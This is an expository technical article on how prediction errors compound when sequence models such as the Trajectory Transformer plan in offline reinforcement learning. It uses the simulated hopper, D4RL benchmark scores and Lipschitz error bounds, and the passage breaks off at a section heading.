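# Compounding Error When Sequence Models Plan One Step at a Time in Offline Control

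## Offline control and models that predict trajectories

Offline control is the problem of learning to act well from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, with no new interaction during training. Most of the literature calls it offline reinforcement learning, and older work calls it batch reinforcement learning. One family of methods trains a sequence model, the kind of neural network that generates text word by word, on the recordings and then plans with it. The model predicts what happens next, the planner feeds that prediction back in as the model's next input, and the model predicts again. A small mistake can therefore affect every later prediction. *Compounding error* is the extra error that arises because earlier errors alter later inputs. It can lead a plan into situations the recordings never covered or cause the planner to miss a better course of action, and a robot that carries out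 such a plan may earn less reward than it could have. It is hard to measure how much of this loss comes from compounding and how much from other faults with similar symptoms.

### A one-legged robot as the running case

The hopper is a simulated figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, and its task is to hop forward without falling over. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, from the non-profit that maintains the simulation software, gives the exact rules. At each step the controller receives eleven numbers, the *state*: the height and lean of the torso, the angles of three joints, and six velocities. It answers with three numbers, the *action*, which are torques at the joints, each between −1 and 1. The simulator then advances by 0.008 seconds and returns a new state and a *reward*:

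$$r = 1 + \text{forward speed} - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

The 1 is a reward for staying upright. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps (eight seconds), a limit called the task's *horizon*. The episode ends early if the torso drops below 0.7 metres (it starts at about 1.25) or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about eleven degrees).

Torque barely affects this sum directly, since its penalty never exceeds 0.003 per step. Falling affects it far more. A hopper that stood still for the full eight seconds would collect about 1,000 points, while one that moved forward at two metres per second and fell after one second would collect fewer than 400. So nearly all of the reward lost to a bad torque is lost later, through the states it leads to.

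In general notation, which follows Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the state, action and reward at step $t$ are $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$. A *policy* $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *dynamics* $T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ assign a probability to each next state, and $d_0$ does the same for the starting state. A *trajectory* $\tau$ is a whole sequence of these, and a policy produces it with probability

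$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, often weighted by a discount factor $\gamma^t$ that shrinks later rewards.

### Why logs alone make it hard

In offline control, the learner works from logged actions chosen by a *behaviour policy* $\pi_\beta$, which may be any rule or person, such as a half-trained controller or the physicians in a set of hospital records. In the product above, a new policy changes only the $\pi$ factors and leaves $T$ as it was. The difficulty is that the learner does not know $T$ and has samples of it only at the states and actions that $\pi_\beta$ reached.

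Levine and colleagues describe the problem as one of counterfactual queries, questions about what would have happened had the agent acted differently. Suppose every logged hop uses gentle torques, and the question is what a full-strength push of the thigh would do in mid-air. In a live simulator, the agent can try the push and, if its prediction was wrong, learn from the resulting fall. With logs alone, a trained network will still output a number for the push, but the data cannot be used to check it. Searching for high return makes this worse, because an optimiser that compares many candidate behaviours tends to choose those whose outcomes are overestimated. When these errors come from a learned model of the world, researchers call this *model exploitation*.

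An offline learner cannot make up for some gaps in its data. For example, if no logged trajectory comes near a fast gait, the learner may have no way to discover one. Levine and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the data cover the high-reward regions well enough, and they add that they know of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

A learner can still do better than the behaviour policy. *D4RL* (Fu et al., 2020) describes one way, called *stitching*. If the logs contain one trajectory from A to B and another from B to C, the learner can join them into a route from A to C that no logged trajectory follows, using only transitions in the data.

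### A policy, a one-step model, or a model of everything

A policy is the easiest thing to fit to a set of logs. Behaviour cloning fits $\pi(a\mid s)$ by ordinary supervised learning, with the logged states as inputs and the logged actions as labels. It does not predict what will happen after an action. It also copies the faults of the policy that generated the logs, unless the bad trajectories are removed first.

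A *one-step dynamics model* estimates $p(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$. For the hopper, it returns a next state for any torques but doesn't predict which torques will be applied. A planner or a separate policy has to propose the actions, and leaving that choice unconstrained is risky. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) compares maximising reward under a learned model, with the actions as free variables, to searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool a classifier.

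A *joint sequence model* fits the probability of whole trajectories, with states, actions and rewards together. The Trajectory Transformer that Janner and colleagues built is such a model. The chain rule of probability breaks the job into pieces:

$$p(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t\mid \tau_{<t})\;p(a_t\mid s_t,\tau_{<t})\;p(r_t\mid s_t,a_t,\tau_{<t})$$

Here $\tau_{<t}$ stands for everything before step $t$. The formula holds for any distribution over trajectories. Each step of the hopper contributes fifteen numbers, so a full episode is a sequence of 15,000. An *autoregressive* sequence model generates these numbers in order, conditioning each one on those already generated. The factor for $a_t$ estimates the behaviour policy, and the factors for $s_t$ and $r_t$ estimate the dynamics and the reward. A joint model therefore contains both a policy and a dynamics model, and actions sampled from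 it tend to resemble those in the logs. Janner and colleagues count this as protection against querying the model on actions it has no data for.

History can help a model predict actions even when, as with the hopper, it adds nothing to what the current state reveals about the next state. Some of the controllers that generated Fu and colleagues' maze datasets track the waypoints they have passed, so the current state alone does not determine their next action. When a dataset combines several policies, the last few steps also help identify which one was acting.

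Training maximises the logarithm of the product, which is a sum with one term per prediction. Each prediction is conditioned on the past, which training takes from the logged data, never from the model's own earlier output. This procedure is called *teacher forcing*, and Janner and colleagues credit it to Williams and Zipser in 1989. It turns trajectory modelling into many supervised problems with known answers, but the training loss then measures only *one-step error*, the error of a single prediction made from true inputs. During planning, the future has not been logged, so the model has to run on its own output. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on predictive models for flying quadrotors, therefore distinguishes the teacher-forced error, measured with true past states as input, from the open-loop rollout error, measured with the model's own past predictions as input. The difference between the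 two is the error that compounding adds.

### Two loops in which a mistake can feed back

In an *imagined rollout* the model's predictions become its own inputs, with no contact with the environment. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the true and the imagined trajectory side by side, with the same starting state and the same fixed list of actions. In simplified notation,

$$s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k),\qquad \hat s_{k+1}=\hat f(\hat s_k,a_k),\qquad \hat s_0=s_0,$$

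where $f$ is the real dynamics and $\hat f$ the learned version. The trouble sits in the $\hat s_k$ on the right-hand side. Suppose the model puts the hopper's lean at 0.10 radians when the real figure would be 0.12. The next prediction then starts from 0.10, and so describes the future of a hopper that does not exist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the name "compounding-error problem" to this loop.

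In *execution* the agent acts in the real environment, which supplies the true next state after every action:

$$a_k=\hat\pi(s_k),\qquad s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k).$$

During execution, the policy receives only real states, so if the hopper leans by 0.12 radians, the policy receives 0.12. But its own actions affect which states it reaches. A slightly wrong torque can leave the torso leaning a little further than it ever did in the logs. The policy has no data for such a lean, so it picks a worse torque. The lean grows, and the episode ends at 0.2 radians. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls this process "compounding errors", while the overview, published the same month, uses that name for error growth in imagined rollouts. An earlier paper, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), gives two corresponding measurements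 for execution. The on-expert error is the error a policy makes along the expert's own trajectories, and the trajectory error is the error that appears once the policy runs by itself.

Most confusion about compounding error comes from mixing up these two loops. An accurate hundred-step rollout does not show that a policy will recover from an unfamiliar lean. Conversely, a planner can do well with a model whose rollouts go wrong after ten steps, provided it observes the real state often enough. Such a planner predicts a future, takes an action and predicts again, so it runs both loops at once, and its final return does not show which loop's errors lowered performance.

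The remedies can even conflict. In the imagined loop, errors can grow further with every step taken without a fresh true state. In execution, however, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* reports that researchers often cite compounding errors as a reason to carry out more actions between observations, because fewer decisions leave fewer chances for error. DAgger, the standard remedy for drift in execution, runs the learned policy, asks an expert for the correct action in the states the policy reached, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. Offline control rules out this interaction, so DAgger can't be used here.

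### The Decision Transformer, which never predicts a state

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a well-known sequence model, has only the execution loop. It is a transformer trained on sequences $(\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots)$ to output $a_t$ from the last few steps of context. The *return-to-go* $\hat R_t=\sum_{t'\ge t} r_{t'}$ is the total reward still to come. To use the model, a person chooses a target return, such as an expert's, and supplies the starting state. The network outputs an action, and the environment carries it out and returns the actual reward and next state. The program subtracts that reward from the target, appends the results to the context, and repeats.

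Decision Transformer generates actions autoregressively, but its input never includes predicted states. Errors must therefore come from its actions and the real states they lead to. Chen and colleagues found that the network could perform well without also being trained to predict states or returns. The target return is the only input that may not match reality. If the target is an expert's return but the hopper is already falling, the logs may never contain that combination, so the network's action would be a guess.

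Part of the appeal of this design is that it avoids *bootstrapping*, which means training an estimate on another estimate. A value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect after action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning, a classic way to learn the best such function, moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next state, so the target itself depends on $Q$. Bootstrapping lets credit for a good landing pass back to the push-off, and it can join parts of different trajectories. But the maximum ranges over every action, logged or not, and tends to pick one that the network overrates. Offline, the agent can't try that action and correct the estimate, so the error spreads to earlier states. This error also compounds, but it does so during training and involves neither of the two loops. Bootstrapping is also slow to pass a distant reward back.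 Chen and colleagues tested this by withholding all reward until the last step of each logged trajectory. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, Conservative Q-Learning, a bootstrapping method that deliberately keeps its estimates low, fell from 58.0 to 5.2 on one hopper dataset, while the Decision Transformer fell from 67.6 to 60.7.

### D4RL and what its scores measure

That scale comes from D4RL, the benchmark that Fu and colleagues published in 2020 and that is still the field's default. Its *random* hopper data come from an untrained policy. The *medium* data are a million steps from a controller whose training stopped early, *medium-replay* is everything that controller experienced on the way to that level (about 200,000 steps), and *medium-expert* mixes expert and weaker data in equal parts. The *normalized score* is

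$$100\times\frac{\text{score}-\text{random score}}{\text{expert score}-\text{random score}}.$$

For the hopper, the expert's raw return is 3,234.3. Behaviour cloning on the medium data returned 923.5, which rescales to 29.0. A hopper would earn more by standing still for eight seconds, so the cloned controller usually fell over. Fu and colleagues evaluate policies by running them in the simulator, because logs don't contain the results of running a new policy and statistical estimates from logs were not reliable enough. A D4RL score therefore measures performance during execution, including the combined effect of faults in the model, the planner and the policy.

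Scores from different papers can be hard to compare. Cloning on "hopper medium" scored 29.0 in Fu and colleagues' tests, 63.9 in Chen and colleagues', and 94.5 in those of Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026). The last group used *Minari*, a library that hosts rebuilt and new datasets because D4RL's own files depend on software that nobody maintains. Their score is barely comparable with the others because it comes from newly trained controllers and reports the best checkpoint of each training run. Younis and colleagues call that choice optimistic, and nobody could make it from logs alone. On two other simulated robots, a score of 100 in Minari corresponds to 1.34 and 1.49 times the return it does in D4RL.

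Comparisons within one table are safer, but they can still mislead about causes. On the medium hopper data, the Decision Transformer beat cloning by 3.7 points, about a tenth of the gap between the two older cloning results. On medium-replay, it scored 82.7 and cloning scored 27.6, but cloning only the tenth of the data with the highest returns reached 70.6.

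## How the Trajectory Transformer plans one step at a time

The Trajectory Transformer (2021) uses its own predictions as input every time it chooses an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as close to a learned simulator plus a planner, whereas the Decision Transformer is closer to a conditional policy. The Trajectory Transformer combines a network that predicts trajectories with a search that uses the network to compare plans.

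### Turning a trajectory into tokens

The network has the same design as GPT language models, which choose the next item from a finite vocabulary. The hopper's states and torques are real numbers, so Janner and colleagues first turned them into discrete *tokens*. They divided the range of each dimension into $V$ intervals, called bins, and replaced each number with the index of its bin. They tested two ways of placing the bin edges.

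*Uniform* bins all have the same width, $(\max - \min)/V$, where the maximum and minimum come from the data for that dimension. With 100 bins, torques between −1 and 1 fall into bins 0.02 wide. Equal widths preserve distances, but a few extreme values widen every bin and can leave many empty. *Quantile* bins each hold the same share of the training data, or 1% with 100 bins, so they are narrower where the data are denser.

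Rounding values to bins limits the accuracy of each one-step prediction. Suppose the hopper's torso angles in the logged data fill the permitted range of ±0.2 radians. A uniform bin is then 0.004 radians wide, so a model that always picks the right bin and reports its midpoint can still be off by 0.002 radians. In an imagined rollout, the model then uses this rounded angle as input to its next prediction. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that binning limits their model's precision, but they found the model much more effective than conventional models with continuous outputs.

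Within each time step the tokens come in a fixed order:

$$s_t^1,\dots,s_t^{11},\;a_t^1,a_t^2,a_t^3,\;r_t,\;R_t$$

Each timestep in the hopper task takes 16 tokens, with eleven for the state, three for the action, one for the reward and one for the *reward-to-go*, $R_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{t'-t}r_{t'}$. The Trajectory Transformer predicts the reward-to-go, whereas the Decision Transformer uses an undiscounted version that a person sets as a target.

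The model predicts each token from all the earlier tokens that fit in its input, including earlier dimensions of the same state. Many dynamics models instead predict a separate Gaussian for each dimension. Predicting token by token lets the predicted knee angle depend on the predicted torso height, and it lets a predicted distribution have more than one peak. However, errors can also spread within a single time step. If the model gets the torso height wrong, it predicts the other ten state dimensions based on the wrong height.

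### The training loss

Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Bootstrapped Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 extension of the method, write out the objective with the reward-to-go included. For a state with $N$ dimensions and an action with $M$, the log-probability of one time step is

$$\begin{aligned}\log P_\theta(\tau_t\mid\tau_{<t}) ={}& \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(s_t^i\mid s_t^{<i},\tau_{<t})+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log P_\theta(a_t^j\mid a_t^{<j},s_t,\tau_{<t})\\ &+\log P_\theta(r_t\mid a_t,s_t,\tau_{<t})+\log P_\theta(R_t\mid r_t,a_t,s_t,\tau_{<t}).\end{aligned}$$

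Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to maximise the sum of this quantity over all time steps. For the hopper, this means 16 equally weighted classification problems per step, each with 100 possible answers. Eleven concern the state and only three concern the action.

Because of teacher forcing, this loss measures only one-step error. It also depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct bin. The loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a neighbouring bin or to one at the far end of the range, although the second mistake would do far more harm to a rollout.

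### Beam search for likely futures and for rewarding ones

Beam search is the standard way to find a probable sentence under a language model. It keeps a fixed number $B$ of partial sequences, called the beam. It extends each by every possible next token, keeps the $B$ most probable results and repeats. At the end it returns the most probable sequence in the beam. This takes far less computation than checking every sequence, but it can miss the most probable one if that sequence starts with relatively improbable tokens.

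Unmodified beam search imitates the behaviour in the logs. Given the current state, it finds a future that is likely under the logs, and the controller takes its first action. Janner and colleagues trained the network on expert data and got average normalized returns of 104 on the hopper and 109 on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. With data from a mediocre controller, the same search would reproduce mediocre behaviour.

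To improve on the logs, the search has to rank futures by reward. Reward tokens arrive only once every 16 tokens, however, so most of the time there is nothing to rank. Janner and colleagues therefore work on two levels. They generate whole transitions according to their likelihood, then treat each transition as if it were a single word and keep the partial plans with the highest predicted return. Elbaz and Salzman (2025), in *Portfolio Beam Search*, give the score of a plan that has reached depth $h$, which in simplified notation is

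$$\text{score}=\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma^{k}\,\hat r_k+\gamma^{h}\hat R_h .$$

The hats mark predictions. The first part adds up the predicted rewards during the plan, and the second estimates the rewards after it ends.

With the published settings, a decision for the hopper goes as follows:

1. The planner takes the observed state, along with recent history. The network's input holds at most five transitions.
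2. For each partial plan, the network generates three torque tokens, drawing each from the 20 it considers likeliest out of 100.
3. The network generates the reward, the reward-to-go and the eleven tokens of the next state. For the state it always takes the single likeliest token.
4. The planner keeps the 256 plans with the highest scores and extends them again, until they are 15 steps long.
5. The controller executes the first action of the best plan and throws the rest away. The simulator returns the real next state, and the process starts again.

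The reward-to-go matters because 15 steps of hopping last only 0.12 seconds. A bad push can cause a fall well after that, and a planner that added up only the rewards inside its horizon would not account for the fall. The estimate's weakness is that it predicts the reward the behaviour policy would collect from that point, while the planner might do better or worse. Janner and colleagues accept this because the estimate only guides the search, and they point out that the value of the behaviour policy is much easier to learn than the value of the best policy.

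### How much of a plan rests on generated tokens

At 16 tokens a step, a 15-step plan is 240 tokens long. The first eleven describe the hopper's actual state, so the network generates up to 229, and nearly all of these serve as input for later ones. Because the context window holds only five transitions, every observed number has dropped out of it by the seventh step, and the network predicts the last nine steps entirely from its own output.

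The planner is also limited because it always takes the likeliest state token. If the network assigns 55% probability to one bin and 45% to another, the plan follows the first and ignores the second. Each sequence of actions therefore gets only one predicted future, even though an environment with random disturbances could have many. The variety in the beam comes mostly from the actions.

Replanning after every action limits the harm from compounding error. The robot never executes the later steps of a plan, so errors in those steps matter only when they lead the planner to rank a worse first action above a better one. This makes the system a *receding-horizon* controller, which plans many steps ahead but executes only the first action before replanning. Janner (2022), in *Sequence modeling solutions for reinforcement learning problems*, notes that a controller could also execute several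 actions before planning again.

Planning this way takes a lot of computing time. A beam of 256 plans with up to 229 generated tokens each can require more than 58,000 tokens to choose three torques. Janner and colleagues reported that choosing an action could take multiple seconds when the context window grew too large, while the hopper's simulator advances by 0.008 seconds per action. A narrower beam or a shorter horizon works equally well in many of their environments, so the published settings are partly a precaution.

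### The scores from 2021

Janner and colleagues tested the planner on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, three each for the hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner). The table gives normalized scores for four of the datasets and the average over all nine. CQL is Conservative Q-Learning.

| Method | HalfCheetah medium-expert | Hopper medium-expert | Hopper medium | Hopper medium-replay | Average of nine |
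|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 59.9 | 79.6 | 63.9 | 27.6 | 47.7 |
| CQL | 91.6 | 105.4 | 58.5 | 95.0 | 77.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 86.8 | 107.6 | 67.6 | 82.7 | 74.7 |
| Trajectory Transformer, uniform bins | 40.8 | 106.0 | 67.4 | 99.4 | 72.6 |
| Trajectory Transformer, quantile bins | 95.0 | 110.0 | 61.1 | 91.5 | 78.9 |

In these 2021 results, the Trajectory Transformer performed about as well as the best methods of its time. Its quantile average was about 1.3 points higher than CQL's, which is about one standard error if the nine published standard errors are independent. The planner predicts states, rewards and values and searches over hundreds of futures. The Decision Transformer does none of this, but its average was only 4.2 points lower.

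Nearly all of the difference in score between quantile and uniform bins comes from one dataset, HalfCheetah medium-expert, where quantile bins scored 95.0 and uniform bins 40.8. Over the other eight datasets, the averages are 76.9 and 76.6. Janner and colleagues attribute the exception to the wide range of velocities in that dataset, which makes uniform bins too coarse to recover the expert's precise torques. If they are right, coarse bins more than halved the score, and a reader who saw only the return could easily have blamed errors that grow over a long rollout.

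That explanation is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues reran the Trajectory Transformer twice, it averaged 70.1 and 69.4, close to the published 72.6 for uniform bins. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, however, their reruns scored 81.4 and 90.5, so coarse bins alone can't account for the published 40.8 unless they binned the data differently. On hopper medium-expert, their reruns scored 66.2 and 67.0, against a published 106.0. Scores on a single dataset can differ by 40 points between runs, so the averages are more reliable than the score on any one dataset.

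In the AntMaze tasks from D4RL, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, whereas the locomotion tasks give a reward at every step. Most logged AntMaze trajectories receive no reward, so their reward-to-go gives the search almost no guidance. Janner and colleagues replaced reward-to-go with a Q-function from Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a method that learns values by bootstrapping. The planner then averaged 84.0 over five datasets from three mazes, compared with 63.2 for a policy extracted directly from the IQL values and 11.8 for the Decision Transformer.

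Janner argues that this works because the planner uses the Q-function only to filter sequences that already have high probability under the network, so local errors in the values do less damage. The result also shows that the planner depends heavily on the value estimate at the end of the plan. On the two datasets from the largest maze, the guided planner still scored only 66.7 and 60.0.

### What better search and better data added

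Later work has separated the quality of the network from the quality of the search. Elbaz and Salzman kept the original trained weights, beam width and horizon, and changed only how the search chooses which plans to keep. Their method, Portfolio Beam Search, treats candidate plans like shares in an investment portfolio. Leaving out a regularising term, it finds non-negative weights $w$, summing to one, that maximise

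$$w^\top\mu-\delta\,w^\top\Sigma\,w .$$

Here $\mu$ holds the predicted returns, and $\delta$ sets how heavily the search penalizes risk. The entries of $\Sigma$ are large for plans with uncertain predicted rewards and for pairs of plans that share many steps. The search then samples the plans to keep in proportion to their weights. Uncertainty counts more later in the plan. With the published discount of 0.99, the variance of a prediction 15 steps ahead gets about 35% more weight than it would without discounting.

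The average over the nine datasets rose from 78.9 to 82.4, and the average standard deviation between runs fell from 12.7 to 4.4. On hopper medium the score rose from 61.1 to 74.5. The network was the same, so better predictions cannot explain the gain. The original planner must have lost some of its score because its search favored the highest predicted return and kept near-copies of the same plan. The new search did worse than the old one on two HalfCheetah datasets. It scored 46.0 against 46.9 on medium, and 92.4 against 95.0 on medium-expert, even after Elbaz and Salzman reduced its caution to almost nothing for medium-expert alone.

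Wang and colleagues changed the training data instead. Their Bootstrapped Transformer first trains normally, then regenerates the last part of logged trajectories, keeps the versions it rates most probable, and trains on those too. Its average score was 81.9, roughly twelve points above their reruns of the original Trajectory Transformer. They tried generating the new endings with teacher forcing and by feeding the model's own predictions back in. The second method drifts further from the logs as errors accumulate, which they consider an advantage because it widens the coverage of a small dataset.

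### Where planners of this kind stand in 2025 and 2026

Most recent autoregressive planners no longer predict every joint and torque one at a time. The Trajectory Autoencoding Planner (TAP), a successor to the Trajectory Transformer, compresses several consecutive actions into one learned code and searches over codes. Its plans therefore have far fewer tokens, and fewer steps where one generated token is used to predict the next. *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (2025) uses the same approach in a planner called L-MAP, and reports that it consistently beat both TAP and the Trajectory Transformer on locomotion tasks with random disturbances.

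*In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a planner called I-TAP, in which each code stands for three actions. I-TAP uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of beam search, sampling several possible futures for each candidate and averaging their returns. Like the Trajectory Transformer, it executes only the first action before planning again. On the medium hopper data, I-TAP scored 81.9 without disturbances and 67.8 when strong hidden forces pushed the robot, compared with 69.1 and 43.9 for TAP.

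Planning over codes does not always beat methods that don't plan. On the medium-replay hopper data without disturbances, I-TAP scored 86.6, while CQL, which does no planning, scored 95.0. When Luo and colleagues turned off the search, performance fell less in the predictable environments than in the noisy ones. That suggests much of the planner's performance in a predictable simulator comes from its learned estimate of which actions are plausible.

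The most direct recent comparison is in *MAGE* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026), whose method also generates tokens autoregressively but first produces a rough outline of the whole trajectory and then adds detail. On nine locomotion datasets, with the four-legged Ant in place of the hopper, MAGE averaged 89.8, IQL 84.0, CQL 83.9, TAP 81.6, the Decision Transformer 81.4 and the Trajectory Transformer 80.4. The comparison combines scores from the original papers with new runs, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The Trajectory Transformer, published in 2021, is still within a few points of every method listed except MAGE.

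The Trajectory Transformer did much worse on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand with many joints. It averaged 21.3, below plain behaviour cloning at 46.8 and MAGE at 66.9. With expert demonstrations of hammering a nail, it scored 1.1 and cloning scored 126.7. Lin and colleagues blame left-to-right generation in general, because it gives a model no view of the whole trajectory. But TAP also plans forward in time, and it averaged 51.9. The number of tokens the Trajectory Transformer needs for each step of controlling a complicated hand is a likelier cause, although no one has tested this by changing the token count alone.

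Lin and colleagues also timed the methods on the hand. The Trajectory Transformer took 12.9 seconds to choose an action, and MAGE took 27 milliseconds. The Trajectory Transformer is therefore too slow for a robot that needs twenty decisions a second, whatever its score.

Much of the competition has since moved to diffusion planners, which start from noise and refine a whole trajectory at once. *Shortcut Trajectory Planning for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its locomotion scores only with diffusion models and consistency models, which are related but faster. Diffusion planners also have to choose which plan to trust. *DPDP* (2026) describes recent ones that use tree search, rank sampled plans or stitch short segments together, but argues that ranking whole plans does not determine which action to take for a given planned transition.

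## How a small prediction error grows along a rollout

By the seventh step of a plan, the Trajectory Transformer predicts entirely from its own output. How much harm this does depends on how the model handles small errors in its input, which some models shrink at each step and others enlarge.

### The error recursion

Take the true and the imagined trajectory again, with the same starting state and the same actions. Let $e_k=\lVert\hat s_k-s_k\rVert$ be the distance between them after $k$ steps, so $e_0=0$. Adding and subtracting $\hat f(s_k,a_k)$, the model's prediction from the true state, splits the next error into two parts:

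$$\hat s_{k+1}-s_{k+1}=\underbrace{\hat f(\hat s_k,a_k)-\hat f(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{inherited error}}+\underbrace{\hat f(s_k,a_k)-f(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{new error}}$$

The new error is the one-step error, which teacher forcing measures. Let $\varepsilon$ be its largest size. The inherited error exists only because the model's input was already wrong. Suppose that, for any two states and the same action, the model's two predictions are at most $L$ times as far apart as the states were. Then the inherited error is at most $L\,e_k$, and

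$$e_{k+1}\le L\,e_k+\varepsilon.$$

The smallest $L$ for which this holds is the model's *Lipschitz constant*. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes the same two causes. The model is imperfect, and at every step after the first it also receives an inaccurate input.

Starting from $e_0=0$, the bound is $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon+L\varepsilon$ after two, and after $n$ steps

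$$e_n\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{n-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}\qquad(L\neq 1).$$

If $L$ is below 1, old errors shrink and the total levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-L)$. If $L$ equals 1, old errors stay the same size and the total grows linearly, as $n\varepsilon$. If $L$ is above 1, old errors grow and the total grows exponentially.

The table gives the bound for a one-step error of 0.01, in standard deviations of the state in the data.

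| $L$ | After 15 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.05 | 0.22 | 2.1 | 26 |

After 100 steps, the largest of these errors is about 130 times the smallest. All three models would score the same on a teacher-forced test, so one-step accuracy does not show how much errors will compound. After 15 steps, the length of the Trajectory Transformer's plans, the largest error is only twice the smallest. The value of $L$ therefore matters much more to a method that predicts hundreds of steps ahead than to a short-horizon planner, unless $L$ is far above 1.

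A token model's bins end at the extremes of the data, so its error could not reach 26. The error would stop growing at about the width of the data's range, by which point the rollout is already useless.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this bound that also covers random dynamics. They measure the distance between two probability distributions by how far probability must be moved to turn one into the other (the Wasserstein distance). In their theorem, $L$ is the smaller of the model's constant and the real system's. The bound can therefore use the real system's constant when the model's is larger, but this comes with a strong requirement that the model's one-step error stay below $\varepsilon$ at every state, including the states it predicts during a rollout. Teacher-forced tests measure error only at logged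 states, so an $\varepsilon$ from such a test justifies the bound only with the model's own $L$.

### What sets the stretching factor

Even an accurate model of an unstable body must amplify small differences between states. When a one-metre pole with its weight at the top is balanced on its end, a small lean grows exponentially at a rate of about 3.1 per second. A hopper's torso is not a pole, but it topples for the same reason. Over 100 hopper steps, which last 0.8 seconds, a small error in the pole's lean grows about twelvefold.

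This holds if the actions are fixed in advance. The Trajectory Transformer instead generates each action after its own predicted state, so the relevant factor $L$ covers both the dynamics and the choice of action. If the logged controller reliably corrected leans, a model that has learned this will also correct them in its imagined rollouts, and $L$ can fall below 1 even though the body is unstable without control.

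Contact causes sharper jumps in error. Suppose a foot comes down at one metre per second and the model puts it one millimetre too low. The imagined foot lands a millisecond early, and for that millisecond it has stopped while the real foot is still moving at full speed, so a tiny error in position becomes a large error in velocity. The velocities may match again once the real foot lands, but by then the real and imagined bodies may have started to turn differently. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Semigroup-JEPA*, trained a model to predict falling and bouncing objects, and it was weakest at predicting how far a triangle rotates. They attribute this mostly to asymmetric contacts that amplify small errors after a collision. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also lists sharp discontinuities in the dynamics, including contact, among the reasons long rollouts are brittle.

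Contact can also raise $\varepsilon$. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) notes that a robot's own motion can be much easier to model than its interaction with other objects. A hopper's rollout therefore probably accumulates little error during long stretches in the air and most of its error during brief landings.

A learned model can also be steeper than the system it imitates. Suppose the model equals the true dynamics plus a small ripple, $0.01\sin(20s)$. Its one-step error never exceeds 0.01, but the ripple can increase the slope by as much as 0.2, enough to raise $L$ from 0.95 to 1.15. A one-step loss hardly penalises such ripples because it compares predictions with the data at single points and does not measure the slope between them. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes compounding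 error mainly to fitting an unconstrained model to a prediction loss.

Flattening the model limits this growth but can make each one-step prediction less accurate. If the real system stretches differences by a factor of 1.05 and the model is limited to 0.95, the model must be wrong by about 0.1 at one standard deviation from the centre, ten times the 0.01 in the table. Asadi and colleagues tested this trade-off on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. They capped the size of the network's weights at various levels, trained a policy inside each learned model, and ran the policies in the real tasks. An intermediate cap gave the best results.

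*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), an independent study of a published model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, measures how training affects this growth. Singh compared models that shared one design but differed in how many steps they had to predict from their own output during training. For each model, Singh started two copies from almost identical internal states, gave them the same joint commands, and measured how fast the gap between them changed.

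| Steps predicted in training | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate per second | +0.61 | +0.44 | −0.43 | −1.13 | −1.38 |

At 50 steps per second, a rate of +0.61 multiplies a small gap by about 1.012 per step on average, and a rate of −1.38 multiplies it by about 0.973. Over 100 steps, the gap would grow 3.4-fold in the model trained one step ahead and shrink to 6% of its original size in the model trained on 32 steps. The robot and the data were the same, so the difference must come from the learned models.

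Across Singh's 57 trained models, those with lower one-step error tended to have higher error after 100 steps (a rank correlation of −0.50). The growth rate alone isn't a reliable guide to that error either. Of the 17 models that did worse after 100 steps than a forecast of no change, 15 had a growth rate of zero or below. The recursion allows for this, because even if a model damps its errors, they level off at $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, which is large if $\varepsilon$ is large. The original developers' released model had low error despite a growth rate of +0.70, but it was trained on about 750 times as much data, which may have included the test trajectories.

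### Why real errors often stay below the bound

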